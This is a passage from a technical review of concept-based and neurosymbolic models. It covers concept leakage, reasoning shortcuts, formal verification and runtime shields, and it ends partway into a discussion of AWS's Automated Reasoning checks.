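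Joint training encourages this behaviour. If the loss is −ln p, scores of 0.95 and 0.85 raise the average concept loss by 0.107 compared with two scores of 1, but the label loss falls from 0.69, the value for a coin toss, to almost nothing. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 6.5. A higher λ doesn't remove the incentive, because scores of 0.999 and 0.99 could carry the same signal while adding less than 0.006 to the average concept loss.

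### The experiments that established leakage

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, returned to the knee X-rays and trained models with only one finding each. A single finding gives fairly little information about the grade, so these models should have done badly. The table shows the range of errors across the ten findings and the error with all ten together.

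| Grade computed from | Error with one finding | Error with all ten |
|---|---|---|
| joint model's scores | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| sequential model's scores | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| independent model's scores | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| the true findings | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model did almost as well with one finding as with ten. For the tenth finding, its error was 0.44, compared with 0.80 for the true finding, so most of the information it used to predict the grade can't have come from the finding itself. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only one of the three methods that works as intended.

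Training the extractor without showing it the labels doesn't fully prevent leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). They removed the 4s and 5s, then trained an extractor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", both false for every remaining image. A second network used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. It should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The scores reflect how much an image resembles a 4 or a 5, and different digits resemble them to different degrees.

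The problem gets worse when a concept is missing. In another of Mahinpei and colleagues' tests, the label depended on three independent concepts, but the model had only two of them. It scored 0.999 at ranking the labels, where 1 is perfect, although a model using only the true values of those two concepts could score at most 0.875. Adding an unnamed slot for the third concept didn't reliably help, because the slot often failed to capture it.

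One remedy is to round each score to yes or no before computing the label. In the bone spur example, both patients would then have the same score, and the model could no longer separate them. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that rounded models lose accuracy because the concepts leave out something the label depends on and because the extractor predicts each concept independently. Their version adds a few unnamed yes-or-no concepts and predicts the concepts one after another. They report accuracy competitive with leaky models and much better results when someone corrects the predicted concepts.

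The unnamed concepts make the problem visible, but clinicians still can't read them. Havasi and colleagues therefore measure how much the named concepts leave out:

completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reveals about another, y is the label, c the named concepts and x the image. A value of 1 means the image adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts give. For the two patients with bone spurs the value is 0, because both have the finding and only the image shows which of them has severe arthritis.

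Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem either. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could together carry a surprising amount of information about the image.

### Measuring leakage since 2025

Recent work has mostly tried to measure leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) distinguishes task leakage, in which a concept's score carries more information about the label than the true concept does, from inter-concept leakage, in which the score carries extra information about other concepts. The spur score has one bit of task leakage because it separates two equally likely diagnoses, while the spur itself gives no information about which is correct.

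These quantities are hard to estimate from real data. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, tested their measure mainly on synthetic data, where they could control the amount of leakage. The measure followed the expected trends, but its stability depended on which classifier they used to estimate it.

A low leakage score can also mislead. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs, each trained once. Task leakage was 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and 0.098 for a concept embedding model, which describes each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score. It was lowest, at 0.002, for ECBM, a design that predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. ECBM's concepts leak almost nothing because the label doesn't depend on them, which also means they can't explain it.

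Two tests in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) are easier to interpret. The first trains a model on shuffled concept labels. If the model's predictions depend on what the concepts mean, its accuracy should drop to chance. Accuracy dropped to chance, or nearly to chance, for a model with rounded concepts and for the paper's own design. It barely changed for a "label-free" model, which gets its concept scores from CLIP instead of from people. The second test gives the model the true value of every concept. This improved the other models but sharply reduced the label-free model's accuracy.

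A hospital with recorded findings could run the second test without retraining anything. If true findings make the grades worse, the model isn't using the findings as a clinician would expect.

The accuracy gained through leakage doesn't help a radiologist who uses the findings to decide whether to believe the grade. Some researchers still defend leakage because a model forced to rely only on its named concepts can be much less accurate.

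### When the model learns the rules too

Even accurate findings without leakage can lead to wrong grades, because the network that computes the grade may have learned the wrong rule. Bortolotti and colleagues call the general problem a joint reasoning shortcut, in which the labels are right but the concepts, the rules or both are wrong. When the rules are fixed instead of learned, only the concepts can be wrong.

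Their example is the parity task again, but no training pair has an even digit before an odd one. A system could still read every odd digit as 1 and every even digit as 0, and it could now learn to subtract the second value from the first. Two even or two odd digits give 0, and an odd digit followed by an even one gives 1, so the system predicts every training label correctly. For an even digit followed by an odd one, it outputs −1, which isn't a valid label.

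When the car's stop rule is fixed, 27 extractors get every label right. If the system also learns the rule, an extractor can get every label right as long as it assigns an empty road different concept values from those it assigns to the three situations that require stopping. There are 108 such extractors, and pairing them with the rules that give the right labels makes 216 combinations. Only 8 of these are correct, even if we accept combinations that swap the concepts' names or reverse yes and no.

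For the parity task with a few digits, Bortolotti and colleagues report 64 shortcuts with fixed rules and about 100,000 with learned ones. (They give the digits as 0 to 4, for which the formula gives 179. The figure of 64 looks like the doubled count for the digits 0 to 3.)

Concept supervision fixes only half of this problem. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on the incomplete set of digit pairs and tested it on the missing pairs. In some versions they labelled every digit. In others they used what the table calls rule supervision, training the inference layer on the true digits and the correct answers.

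| Concept supervision | Rule supervision | F1 for labels, familiar pairs | F1 for labels, missing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| no | yes | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| yes | no | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| yes | yes | 0.97 | 0.97 |

With concept supervision alone, the system did well on familiar pairs and badly on those missing from training, in which an even digit is followed by an odd one. The learned rule was at fault, since the inference layer scored only 0.31 on the missing pairs even when the researchers gave it the true digits. The system had learned to read digits from the concept labels, but it had no examples from which to learn the rule for these pairs.

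Medical data could easily have gaps of this kind. If narrowing and bone spurs nearly always appear together in the training X-rays, a network can base the grade on either one. It would then misgrade a patient who has narrowing but no spurs, even if it judges both findings correctly. If a diagnosis has written criteria, developers can avoid this by programming the criteria instead of having the network learn them.

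### Concepts marked by vision-language models

When nobody has recorded the findings, developers can use a vision-language model, which relates images to text, to mark them. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared three such models' marks with reference labels. Precision is the share of a model's marks that are right, and recall is the share of the concepts present that the model marked. The figures are averages over all the concepts in each dataset.

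| Annotator | Faces: precision, recall | Birds: precision, recall | Synthetic shapes: precision, recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.58, 0.65 | 0.53, 0.58 | 0.32, 0.30 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.56, 0.54 | 0.97, 0.90 | 0.18, 0.64 |
| LLaVA | 0.69, 0.67 | 0.92, 0.66 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Even the best annotator for faces got 31% of its marks wrong and missed 33% of the concepts present. Debole and colleagues suspect that the synthetic shapes, although simple, looked too different from the images the models were trained on.

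They then compared bottleneck models trained on these marks with ones trained on the reference labels. Their leakage score, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much better a simple classifier can predict the label from the model's concepts than from the true ones, starting with the concepts least related to the label.

| Dataset | Source of the concept labels | F1 for labels | Concept score | Leakage |
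|---|---|---|---|---|
| shapes | reference labels | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| shapes | CLIP | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| faces | reference labels | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| faces | Grounding DINO | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| birds | reference labels | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| birds | Grounding DINO | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.02 |

On face images, the model that scored much worse on concepts predicted the label (the celebrity's gender) slightly better, so label accuracy did not reveal the poor concepts. The concept score is supposed to be an AUC, for which random guessing gives 0.5. Averages near 0.3 are hard to explain on that scale, so the comparison between models is safer to rely on than the values.

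These annotators are small and old by current standards, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes. Better annotations wouldn't eliminate leakage, though, because the models trained on reference labels leaked too. None of the datasets is medical, and Grounding DINO's precision ranged from 18% to 97% depending on the images, so a hospital would have to measure the error for each finding on its own X-rays.

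A few expert labels may be enough to improve on automatic ones. In *Concepts Worth Having*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) combined a vision-language model with a small number of human annotations. This produced more accurate concepts than the model alone, even when people annotated only 1% of the data. For a collection the size of the knee dataset, that would be about 364 X-rays.

### Whether findings improve people's decisions

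Very few studies have tested these models with clinicians. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which twelve doctors, consultants and trainees with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten skin images. As a second opinion, they saw a concept bottleneck model's diagnosis and 22 findings, such as "plaque" and "scale", which they could change with sliders. The model was right on 70% of the images in the study. Seven participants changed at least one finding. They made 93 changes in all, and 14 of these changed the model's diagnosis.

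Furby and colleagues found no significant gain in accuracy in these studies, which also included 104 lay people playing blackjack. Changing concepts often made people trust the model more, sometimes when it was wrong. The clinical test can't show whether the findings helped, because every clinician saw them and could change them. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* and add that the test had no group without AI support.

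The model's reported concept accuracy of 91% is also less impressive than it sounds, because some findings appeared in as few as 50 of about 3,900 images. An extractor that never reported a finding that rare would be right about it almost 99% of the time.

Bogani and colleagues ran a much larger test that included the missing control groups, but the participants were lay people. In one study, 363 participants judged whether emails were fraudulent, and in the other, 342 classified sparrows as one of two species. Each person classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them.

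| Support | Accuracy, emails | Accuracy, birds |
|---|---|---|
| none | 76% | 73% |
| model's label | 81% | 79% |
| label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| label and concepts that users can change | 83% | 83% |

Showing concepts gave at most a small benefit over showing the label, and none of the overall differences between the three kinds of support was statistically significant. The concepts did help in one important case, when the model misclassified an email. People who saw the concepts then answered correctly 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label.

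About a third of the people who could change the concepts never did. In the bird study, those who changed them reached 86%, significantly more than the group that saw only labels. They may simply have been more motivated, although the same comparison showed no gain for emails.

People also missed most of the model's mistakes. In the email study, they changed 22% of the wrong concepts and 9% of the correct ones. In the bird study, they changed 33% and 5%. If one concept in ten were wrong, about four out of five changes in the email study would have replaced a correct value. People may have made some of these changes to see how the model responded, but Koh and colleagues' simulated corrections, which were always right, poorly predict what users do.

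The best argument for inspectable findings is that they give a clinician something specific to check. A radiologist can look for a bone spur on the X-ray but can't check a bare grade without redoing the whole reading. Named concepts may also make a model less dependent on irrelevant features of an image. Koh and colleagues trained models on pictures in which each bird species had a matching background, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63% of the birds wrong, compared with 48% to 50% for the concept models. A change of hospital might have a similar effect if the old X-rays carried marks that happened to correlate with the diagnosis, though no one has shown this for the knee model.

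A correct finding is not evidence that the model used it to reach the grade. Leakage or a wrongly learned rule can make the stated reason false, and the clinician would see a plausible list of findings either way. For now, clinicians can use the findings as a checklist for their own reading, but they shouldn't trust a grade more because the findings look right. To learn whether the findings improve diagnoses, researchers would need to test radiologists under Bogani and colleagues' four conditions, using X-rays from a hospital that supplied no training data.

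## Formal proofs and runtime shields that depend on learned concepts

Accuracy tests on X-rays or dashcam images check a finite number of cases. Formal verification aims to prove a property for every possible input. A shield, which blocks or reweights an agent's actions at run time, aims to enforce a safety rule at every step. Both methods require an exact statement of the property or rule, but "the car stops for every pedestrian" is hard to state exactly in terms of the pixels that the car's network takes as input.

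Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use stop signs to illustrate the difficulty of specifying a concept formally. Existing tools can prove simple constraints on a network's inputs and outputs, such as "no image within a distance ε of this one changes the output". A rule about stop signs would have to describe the position, shape, colour and angle of every possible stop sign in pixel values. Anyone who could write that description could program a detector directly, without machine learning.

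One solution is to define "stop sign" with a second neural network, called a specification network, that is trained only to recognise stop signs. The property to prove is then that if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network outputs "decelerate".

### From a sentence to a solver query

The method turns such a property into a search problem:

1. Write the property in three parts: a condition on the inputs (both networks receive the same image), what the networks compute, and a requirement on their outputs.
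2. Give every neuron a variable and write its calculation as a constraint. A ReLU neuron, the type used in the experiments, outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and 0 otherwise.
3. Join the constraints for both networks into one formula.
4. Add the opposite of the requirement: the defining network outputs "yes" and the driving network does not output "decelerate".
5. Ask a solver for an image that satisfies all of this. If there is none, the property holds for every possible image. If there is one, it is a counterexample that engineers can inspect.

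(The paper's main theorem has the last step the wrong way round, with a solution proving the property, but its background section has it right.)

In a simple example, an image has one pixel, with brightness x between 0 and 1. The defining network reports a pedestrian when x is above 0.5, and the car stops when x is above 0.6. The solver looks for a counterexample, an x above 0.5 but not above 0.6, and finds 0.55. If the car stopped whenever x was above 0.5, there would be no counterexample and the proof would succeed. That proof would still be valid if real pedestrians were present whenever x was above 0.45, even though the car would not stop for a pedestrian at 0.48.

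### Proofs on digits and traffic signs

Xie and colleagues extended the Marabou solver to handle several networks at once. They ran 2,200 tasks on handwritten digits and German traffic signs, with a 30-minute limit per task.

| Property | Digits | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|
| if the defining network detects a class, the tested network outputs that class | counterexamples, one timeout | proved every time |
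| on familiar-looking images, the tested network classifies with high confidence | counterexamples | counterexamples |
| two networks of different design give nearly the same outputs | counterexamples | counterexamples |

The networks were tiny. For the first property, the traffic sign images had 16 × 16 pixels, the tested network had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and the defining network had three of 5 neurons. The researchers had not trained the networks to satisfy the properties, so the many counterexamples are unsurprising.

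The proofs on traffic signs are more surprising because they require two separately trained networks to agree on every possible setting of the pixels, including random noise. Xie and colleagues think the low resolution explains this agreement. But the defining networks, with only 15 hidden neurons, may never have detected their sign at all, in which case the property would hold for any tested network. The paper gives no accuracy for the defining networks, so this remains possible. One more solver query, searching for any image on which the defining network outputs "yes", would settle the question.

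For the second property, the defining network was an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input and does so poorly on unfamiliar images. Counterexamples looked like digits when the property included the autoencoder, but were often random noise when it didn't. *VeriFlow* (2024) instead uses a network that estimates how probable an input is. Both approaches make counterexamples more useful, but they add another learned definition, this time of "realistic". If the network classifies a pedestrian in a carnival costume as unrealistic, the proof doesn't cover that pedestrian.

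A general-purpose model can also supply the concept definitions. Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, built a map between an image classifier's internal activity and CLIP's, so that engineers can write properties using concepts that CLIP recognises. They then don't need to train a network for each concept. However, the proof depends on both CLIP and the map, and CLIP often mislabelled concepts in Debole and colleagues' tests.

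### When the defining network misses a pedestrian

Suppose a proof shows that a car stops whenever the network that defines "pedestrian" reports one, but the network reports none in 2% of scenes that contain one. Of 10,000 scenes with a pedestrian, the proof covers 9,800. The car may also stop in some of the other 200, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Developers can therefore claim only that the car fails to stop in at most 2% of scenes with a pedestrian, and only for scenes like those used to measure the network's miss rate.

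Developers could get a similar figure without a proof by testing the car on the same labelled scenes. The proof is worth the effort if the defining network is much better at finding pedestrians than the car is, or if many manufacturers can use the same well-tested network. Xie and colleagues suggest that regulators or certification bodies could provide such networks. But a good pedestrian detector is large, and their solver worked on networks with a few dozen neurons.

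A shared error is more serious, because the proof can't expose it. Suppose the car and the defining network each miss 2% of pedestrians, independently of each other. In 10,000 scenes, each with one pedestrian, the car would drive on in about 196 where the defining network detects the pedestrian and about 4 where both miss. The 196 are counterexamples, so the proof fails until developers have eliminated them. Once the proof succeeds, any pedestrian the car still misses is one that the defining network also misses.

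Developers can make the proof succeed by improving the car, or by choosing a defining network with the same blind spots as the car's own network. If both networks learned from images that contained no wheelchair users, the proof may succeed even though the car doesn't stop for them. Xie and colleagues therefore advise training the defining network on different data, preferably with a different architecture too. This makes the proof harder to obtain, and an easy proof is a reason to check how similar the two networks are.

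In the extreme case, a proof that a neurosymbolic car stops for pedestrians defines "pedestrian" as whatever the car's own concept classifies as one, so the stop rule alone guarantees the property. Marconato and colleagues list this kind of verification among the uses that wrong grounding undermines.

### Bounding the effect of small changes to an image

The solver method doesn't handle systems that reason with probabilities, such as DeepProbLog. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, prove something narrower about these systems. They take an image x and a small number ε, allow every pixel to change by up to ε, and calculate limits on the probability of each label:

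lowest and highest p(y | x′), over every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

One method compiles the rules into a circuit that uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication, and attaches it to the neural network so that existing verification tools can treat the two as one network. The tools carry a range of values through each step instead of a single value. Suppose a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, and the permitted input changes leave the probability of "red light" between 0.85 and 0.95 and that of "pedestrian" between 0.1 and 0.3. The probability that neither is present is then between 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.035 and 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135, so the probability of "stop" stays between 0.865 and 0.965.

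These ranges can be wider than necessary. If "brake" lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and "accelerate" is its complement, then "accelerate" lies between 0.1 and 0.4. Adding the ranges gives 0.7 to 1.3, although the two values always add up to 1. Wide ranges can make the method fail to prove a true property, but it never proves a false one.

Exact limits are expensive to compute. With n network outputs, the extremes can lie at any of 2ⁿ combinations of highest and lowest values. Manginas and colleagues compared their approximation with a method that computes the rule part exactly, on sums of handwritten digits with ε = 0.001:

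| Digits in the sum | Sums proved stable, exact rule part | Sums proved stable, approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.17% | 86.11% |
| 4 | 81.33% | 81.21% |
| 5 | 78.31% | 76.67% |

The approximation lost very little and scaled far better than the exact method, which did not finish any case within 72 hours with ε = 0.01 and five or six digits. Marabou took an average of 314 seconds per image to check the digit network without the rules.

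Manginas and colleagues also tested dashcam frames from the ROAD-R dataset, using two six-layer networks and colour images of 240 × 320 pixels. One network detected red lights and stopped cars with 97.2% accuracy, and the other chose whether to brake or accelerate. The rule was that the car brakes if there is a red light or a car in front. They counted a frame as robust if the probability of obeying this rule stayed above 0.5 under every permitted change.

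| Largest change per pixel (ε) | Robust frames |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

Verifying each frame took about 0.09 seconds, which is impressive for an image of 230,400 numbers, but the permitted changes are tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is about 0.004, and the guarantee no longer holds at a quarter of a step. Fog, glare or a dirty lens would change the image far more. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained specifically for verification would allow much larger changes.

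The driving property also takes the detector's outputs as the truth. The probability of obeying the rule is:

p(brake) + p(accelerate) × (1 − p(red light)) × (1 − p(car in front))

If the detector misses a red light and reports a clear road, the last two factors are both 1, and the result is 1 even if the car accelerates. The frame then counts as robust as long as the detector keeps missing the light. Similarly, a network that flips every bit in the XOR task could pass a robustness check on every image.

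*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) includes measured errors in the proof. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to find a margin that contains the true value with a chosen probability. The margins differ between regions of the state space because perception is worse in some situations than in others. The method then calculates every state the system could reach if perception errors stay within the margins. In one test, a network estimated the car's state from images in Mountain Car, a standard control problem in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill.

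No proof yet covers realistic images, large networks and well-defined concepts together. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026), a research agenda for robots and other physical systems, describes verification as "fundamentally constrained by the lack of semantically meaningful verification abstractions".

### Shields that reweight actions

Researchers introduced shields to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, to keep the agent safe while it learns. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds the shield from a logical safety rule and a simplified model of the environment, so it works with any learning algorithm. The main drawback is that someone has to supply an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations.

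Early shields treated each action as either safe or unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, replaced this with a probability. Neural networks estimate facts such as "obstacle in front", and a probabilistic logic program uses them to work out how likely each action is to be safe. The shield then changes the agent's choice of action as follows:

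π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) × π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) × π(a′ | s), summed over every action a′

Here s is the situation, π(a | s) is the probability that the agent would choose action a without shielding, and π⁺(a | s) is the probability after shielding. Shielding makes actions that are safer than average more likely and the others less likely.

In a simplified version of the paper's car example, the agent accelerates or brakes with equal probability. Braking is always safe, and accelerating with a pedestrian in front causes a crash 90% of the time. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.8, accelerating is safe with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.28. The average safety is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64, so the new probability of accelerating is (0.5 × 0.28)/0.64, or about 0.22. The table shows the results for different network outputs when there really is a pedestrian.

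| Predicted probability of a pedestrian | Estimated safety of accelerating | Probability of accelerating after shielding | Real risk of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

Without a shield, the risk would be 0.45, so a shield that misses the pedestrian does not reduce the risk. Even with perfect perception, the risk is 0.08, because this kind of shield rules out an action only if it estimates the action's safety as zero.

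Yang and colleagues prove that a shielded agent is always at least as safe as the unshielded one, according to the shield's own estimates. In the example, with a predicted probability of 0.8, the estimated safety rises from 0.64 to 0.84. But real safety can fall if the concepts are wrong. Suppose an agent steers left or right with equal probability, with an obstacle on the left. If the extractor has swapped "obstacle on the left" with "obstacle on the right", the shield makes the agent steer left every time. The risk of a crash rises from 50% to 100%, while the estimated safety rises to 1.

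### Results with noisy sensors

Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary learning agent with one whose shield blocks actions outright and one with a probabilistic shield. They used three simple games. In Stars, an agent collects stars and avoids fires; in Pacman, the fires move; and in Car Racing, a car must stay off the grass. The table shows safety violations during training with noisy sensors. The scale differs between games.

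| Task | No shield | Blocking shield | Probabilistic shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, predictable movement | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Stars, random movement | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.17 |

The probabilistic shield had the fewest violations in five of the six tasks, but many still occurred. In Pacman with one ghost, 0.65 corresponds to about 4,550 violations over 600,000 training steps. Part of the improvement came from an extra training penalty for unsafe behaviour, based on the Semantic Loss.

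The sensors were neural networks trained on 2,000 to 3,000 labelled images per game until their accuracy exceeded 99% on 100 validation examples, so they had little noise. The probabilistic shield averaged 0.33 with these sensors and 0.34 with perfect ones, so the noise had no visible effect. The experiment shows that using probabilities works better than rounding them to yes or no, but not how the shield would cope if the learned concepts meant something other than what was intended.

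Correct concepts can also be insufficient. In Car Racing, even with perfect sensors, the blocking shield led to more violations than using no shield on both tracks (0.84 against 0.60, and 0.67 against 0.55). The sensors detected grass but not the car's speed, so the shield could not account for the car's momentum.

A shield that looks further ahead can prevent more violations, but its rules become larger and slower to evaluate. In Pacman, extending the shield's view from one step to three reduced violations from 0.82 to 0.57, but the compiled rules grew from 116 elements to 8,246. At four steps, they reached 373,676 elements and took 27 seconds to evaluate. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) extends the method to options, which are actions that last several steps. Neural networks may still supply the facts, so the shield still depends on their concepts.

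### Shields that allow for perception errors

Other recent shields treat the network's output as fallible evidence about the situation. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, studied an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Conformal prediction turns the network's single estimate of the aircraft's position into a set of possible positions that contains the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it is safe for every position in the set. If no action qualifies, the aircraft is stuck and a person has to take over.

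The paper also gives an upper limit on total risk for an aircraft that has perfect perception and never gets stuck. If the shield accepts actions with a risk of up to λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.001, this limit is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, so a long journey needs a very small λ.

Conformal prediction requires the labelled examples to resemble the situations that arise in use. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, point out that changing how the aircraft steers can break this condition, because it changes which positions the aircraft visits. They instead measure how often the network gives each output in each true state, and put a confidence interval around each rate. Their shield tracks all the beliefs about the true state that are consistent with these intervals, and allows an action only if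 it is safe enough under each one.

Suppose a car's extractor missed 2 of 100 labelled pedestrians. The 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from about 0.2% to 7%. Suppose also that 5% of scenes contain a pedestrian and the extractor never gives a false alarm. When it predicts "no pedestrian", the chance that one is present is 0.1% if the miss rate is 2%, but 0.37% if the miss rate is 7%. A shield that requires 99.8% safety would let the car go if it used the 2% estimate, but would block it if it used the whole interval. With 200 misses among 10,000 pedestrians, the interval narrows to about 1.7% to 2.3%, and the shield would let the car go even if it used the whole interval.

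This approach also gives some protection against wrong grounding, because it relies on what the outputs meant in labelled data rather than on their names. If the extractor reports "red light" for every pedestrian, the measured rates will show this, and the shield will treat "red light" as a possible pedestrian. This protection requires labelled concepts.

The guarantee holds only if the true error rates lie within the intervals, and a new camera or a snowy winter could push them outside. The model also treats errors in successive frames as independent given the true state. A real network that misses a pedestrian in one frame will often miss the same person in the next, so a series of "no pedestrian" readings is weaker evidence than the model assumes. In the four case studies, the fully guaranteed version was too slow for the largest models. A faster version based on sampling could handle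 them, but Scarbro and Mangal do not give it the same guarantee.

### Swapped symbols that a single task does not reveal

Agents can also learn their concepts from rewards alone. In *Neural Reward Machines*, Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024) trained an agent on a grid inspired by Minecraft, containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. The agent knew the task in symbols, for example "visit the pickaxe and the door, in either order", but didn't know which symbol belonged to which cell. Rewards increased as it got closer to completing the task, and it used them to learn both how to move and what the symbols meant. It received nearly as much reward as an agent given the correct meanings from the start.

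The researchers also counted the readings that fit each task perfectly. With five symbols, including one for an empty cell, there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible readings. Of these, 54 fit a task that requires visiting two items in any order. The two items can keep their names or swap them, and each of the other three symbols can stand for any of those three, which gives 2 × 27. If the order matters, the two items can't swap names, so 27 readings fit.

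A misreading that is harmless in one task can be harmful in the next. An agent that swaps the pickaxe and the door will fail if the new task is to visit the pickaxe first. An agent that reads lava as an empty cell can complete the original task every time, but will walk into the lava when a new task forbids touching it. Only 4 of the 54 readings would also work for the task "visit the pickaxe, then the door, and never touch the lava".

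The warning about transfer to new tasks comes from an overview by Marconato and colleagues, which Umili co-wrote. Umili and colleagues did not test such transfer themselves. Marconato and colleagues also say that these shortcuts only rename symbols and never merge them, but the published counts include merged symbols. Of the 54 readings, only 12 keep all five symbols distinct, while the other 42 merge symbols that the task doesn't use, which can include lava.

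In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines* (2025), the agent learns both the task description and the symbols. An expert no longer has to write the task down, but joint reasoning shortcuts become possible.

### The assumption behind each guarantee

| Method | What it guarantees | What has to be true of the concepts |
|---|---|---|
| proof with a defining network | the required output whenever the defining network detects the concept | the defining network detects every real case |
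| limits under small image changes | the label's probability stays within a range near a given image | the concepts are right for that image |
| probabilistic logic shield | the estimated safety never falls | the concept probabilities are accurate and the rules cover every relevant danger |
| conformal shield | the predicted set contains the true state with a chosen probability | the labelled examples resemble the situations met in use |
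| interval shield | a minimum level of safety, with high probability | the real error rates lie within the measured intervals |

The first three methods define a concept by a network's output, so if the grounding is wrong, the guarantee is still formally valid but applies to a different concept from the one intended. Engineers who use these methods should report the miss rate of the defining network or extractor alongside the proof. The guarantees of the two shields in the last rows account for measured errors, so these shields are the better choice where labelled data exist and the system is small enough.

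## Language models that translate policies into logic

Developers can also check a chatbot's answers about refunds or parental leave against written rules. A large language model usually extracts the concepts, which come from sentences instead of images. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells such a system, called Automated Reasoning checks. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the system's design and calls it ARc. In ARc, language models translate the written rules into logic as well as extracting the concepts, so either the translated rules or the concepts can be wrong.

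### From a policy document to a verdict

ARc works as follows:

1. A language model splits the policy document into passages and translates each one into variables and logical rules. Each variable has a name, a type and a description in plain English. For example, isLowSeason is a yes-or-no variable for "whether the admission day is in the low season".
2. The system merges variables that seem to mean the same thing and joins the rules into one policy model.
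3. People can inspect, test and correct the policy model, but this step is optional.
4. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer three times into a premise and a conclusion, using the policy's variables.
5. A solver compares the translations. By default, all three must agree.
6. The solver tests the conclusion against the rules and returns a verdict.

| Verdict | Meaning |
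|---|---|
| Valid | the conclusion follows from the premise and the rules |
| Invalid | the conclusion contradicts them |
| Satisfiable | the conclusion is possible but doesn't follow |
| Impossible | the premise contradicts the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | the translations disagree |
| No translations | the policy has no variables for the text |

The variables are the system's concepts, and they are grounded mainly through their descriptions, which AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* calls "the primary factor in translation accuracy".

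An and colleagues use a park's admission policy to show what the solver adds. In their example, a chatbot wrongly tells a senior with $35.40 that this is not enough for a low-season visit. Paying entirely in cash would cost $35.75, which is the $37.50 fee less 40%, plus a $10 processing charge and 10% tax. But visitors can also pay part of the fee with credits that cost 60 cents per dollar, although using them caps the discount at 25%. The fee and processing charge then come to $38.125. Fifteen credits cost $9, the remaining $23.125 is paid in cash, and the total with tax is about $35.34. The solver found this option and returned "Satisfiable", while two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's wrong answer.

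### What the 99% measures

When AWS released the service in August 2025, AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) promised "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) repeats the figure. In An and colleagues' main test, the only ARc score above 99% is for what they call soundness:

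soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

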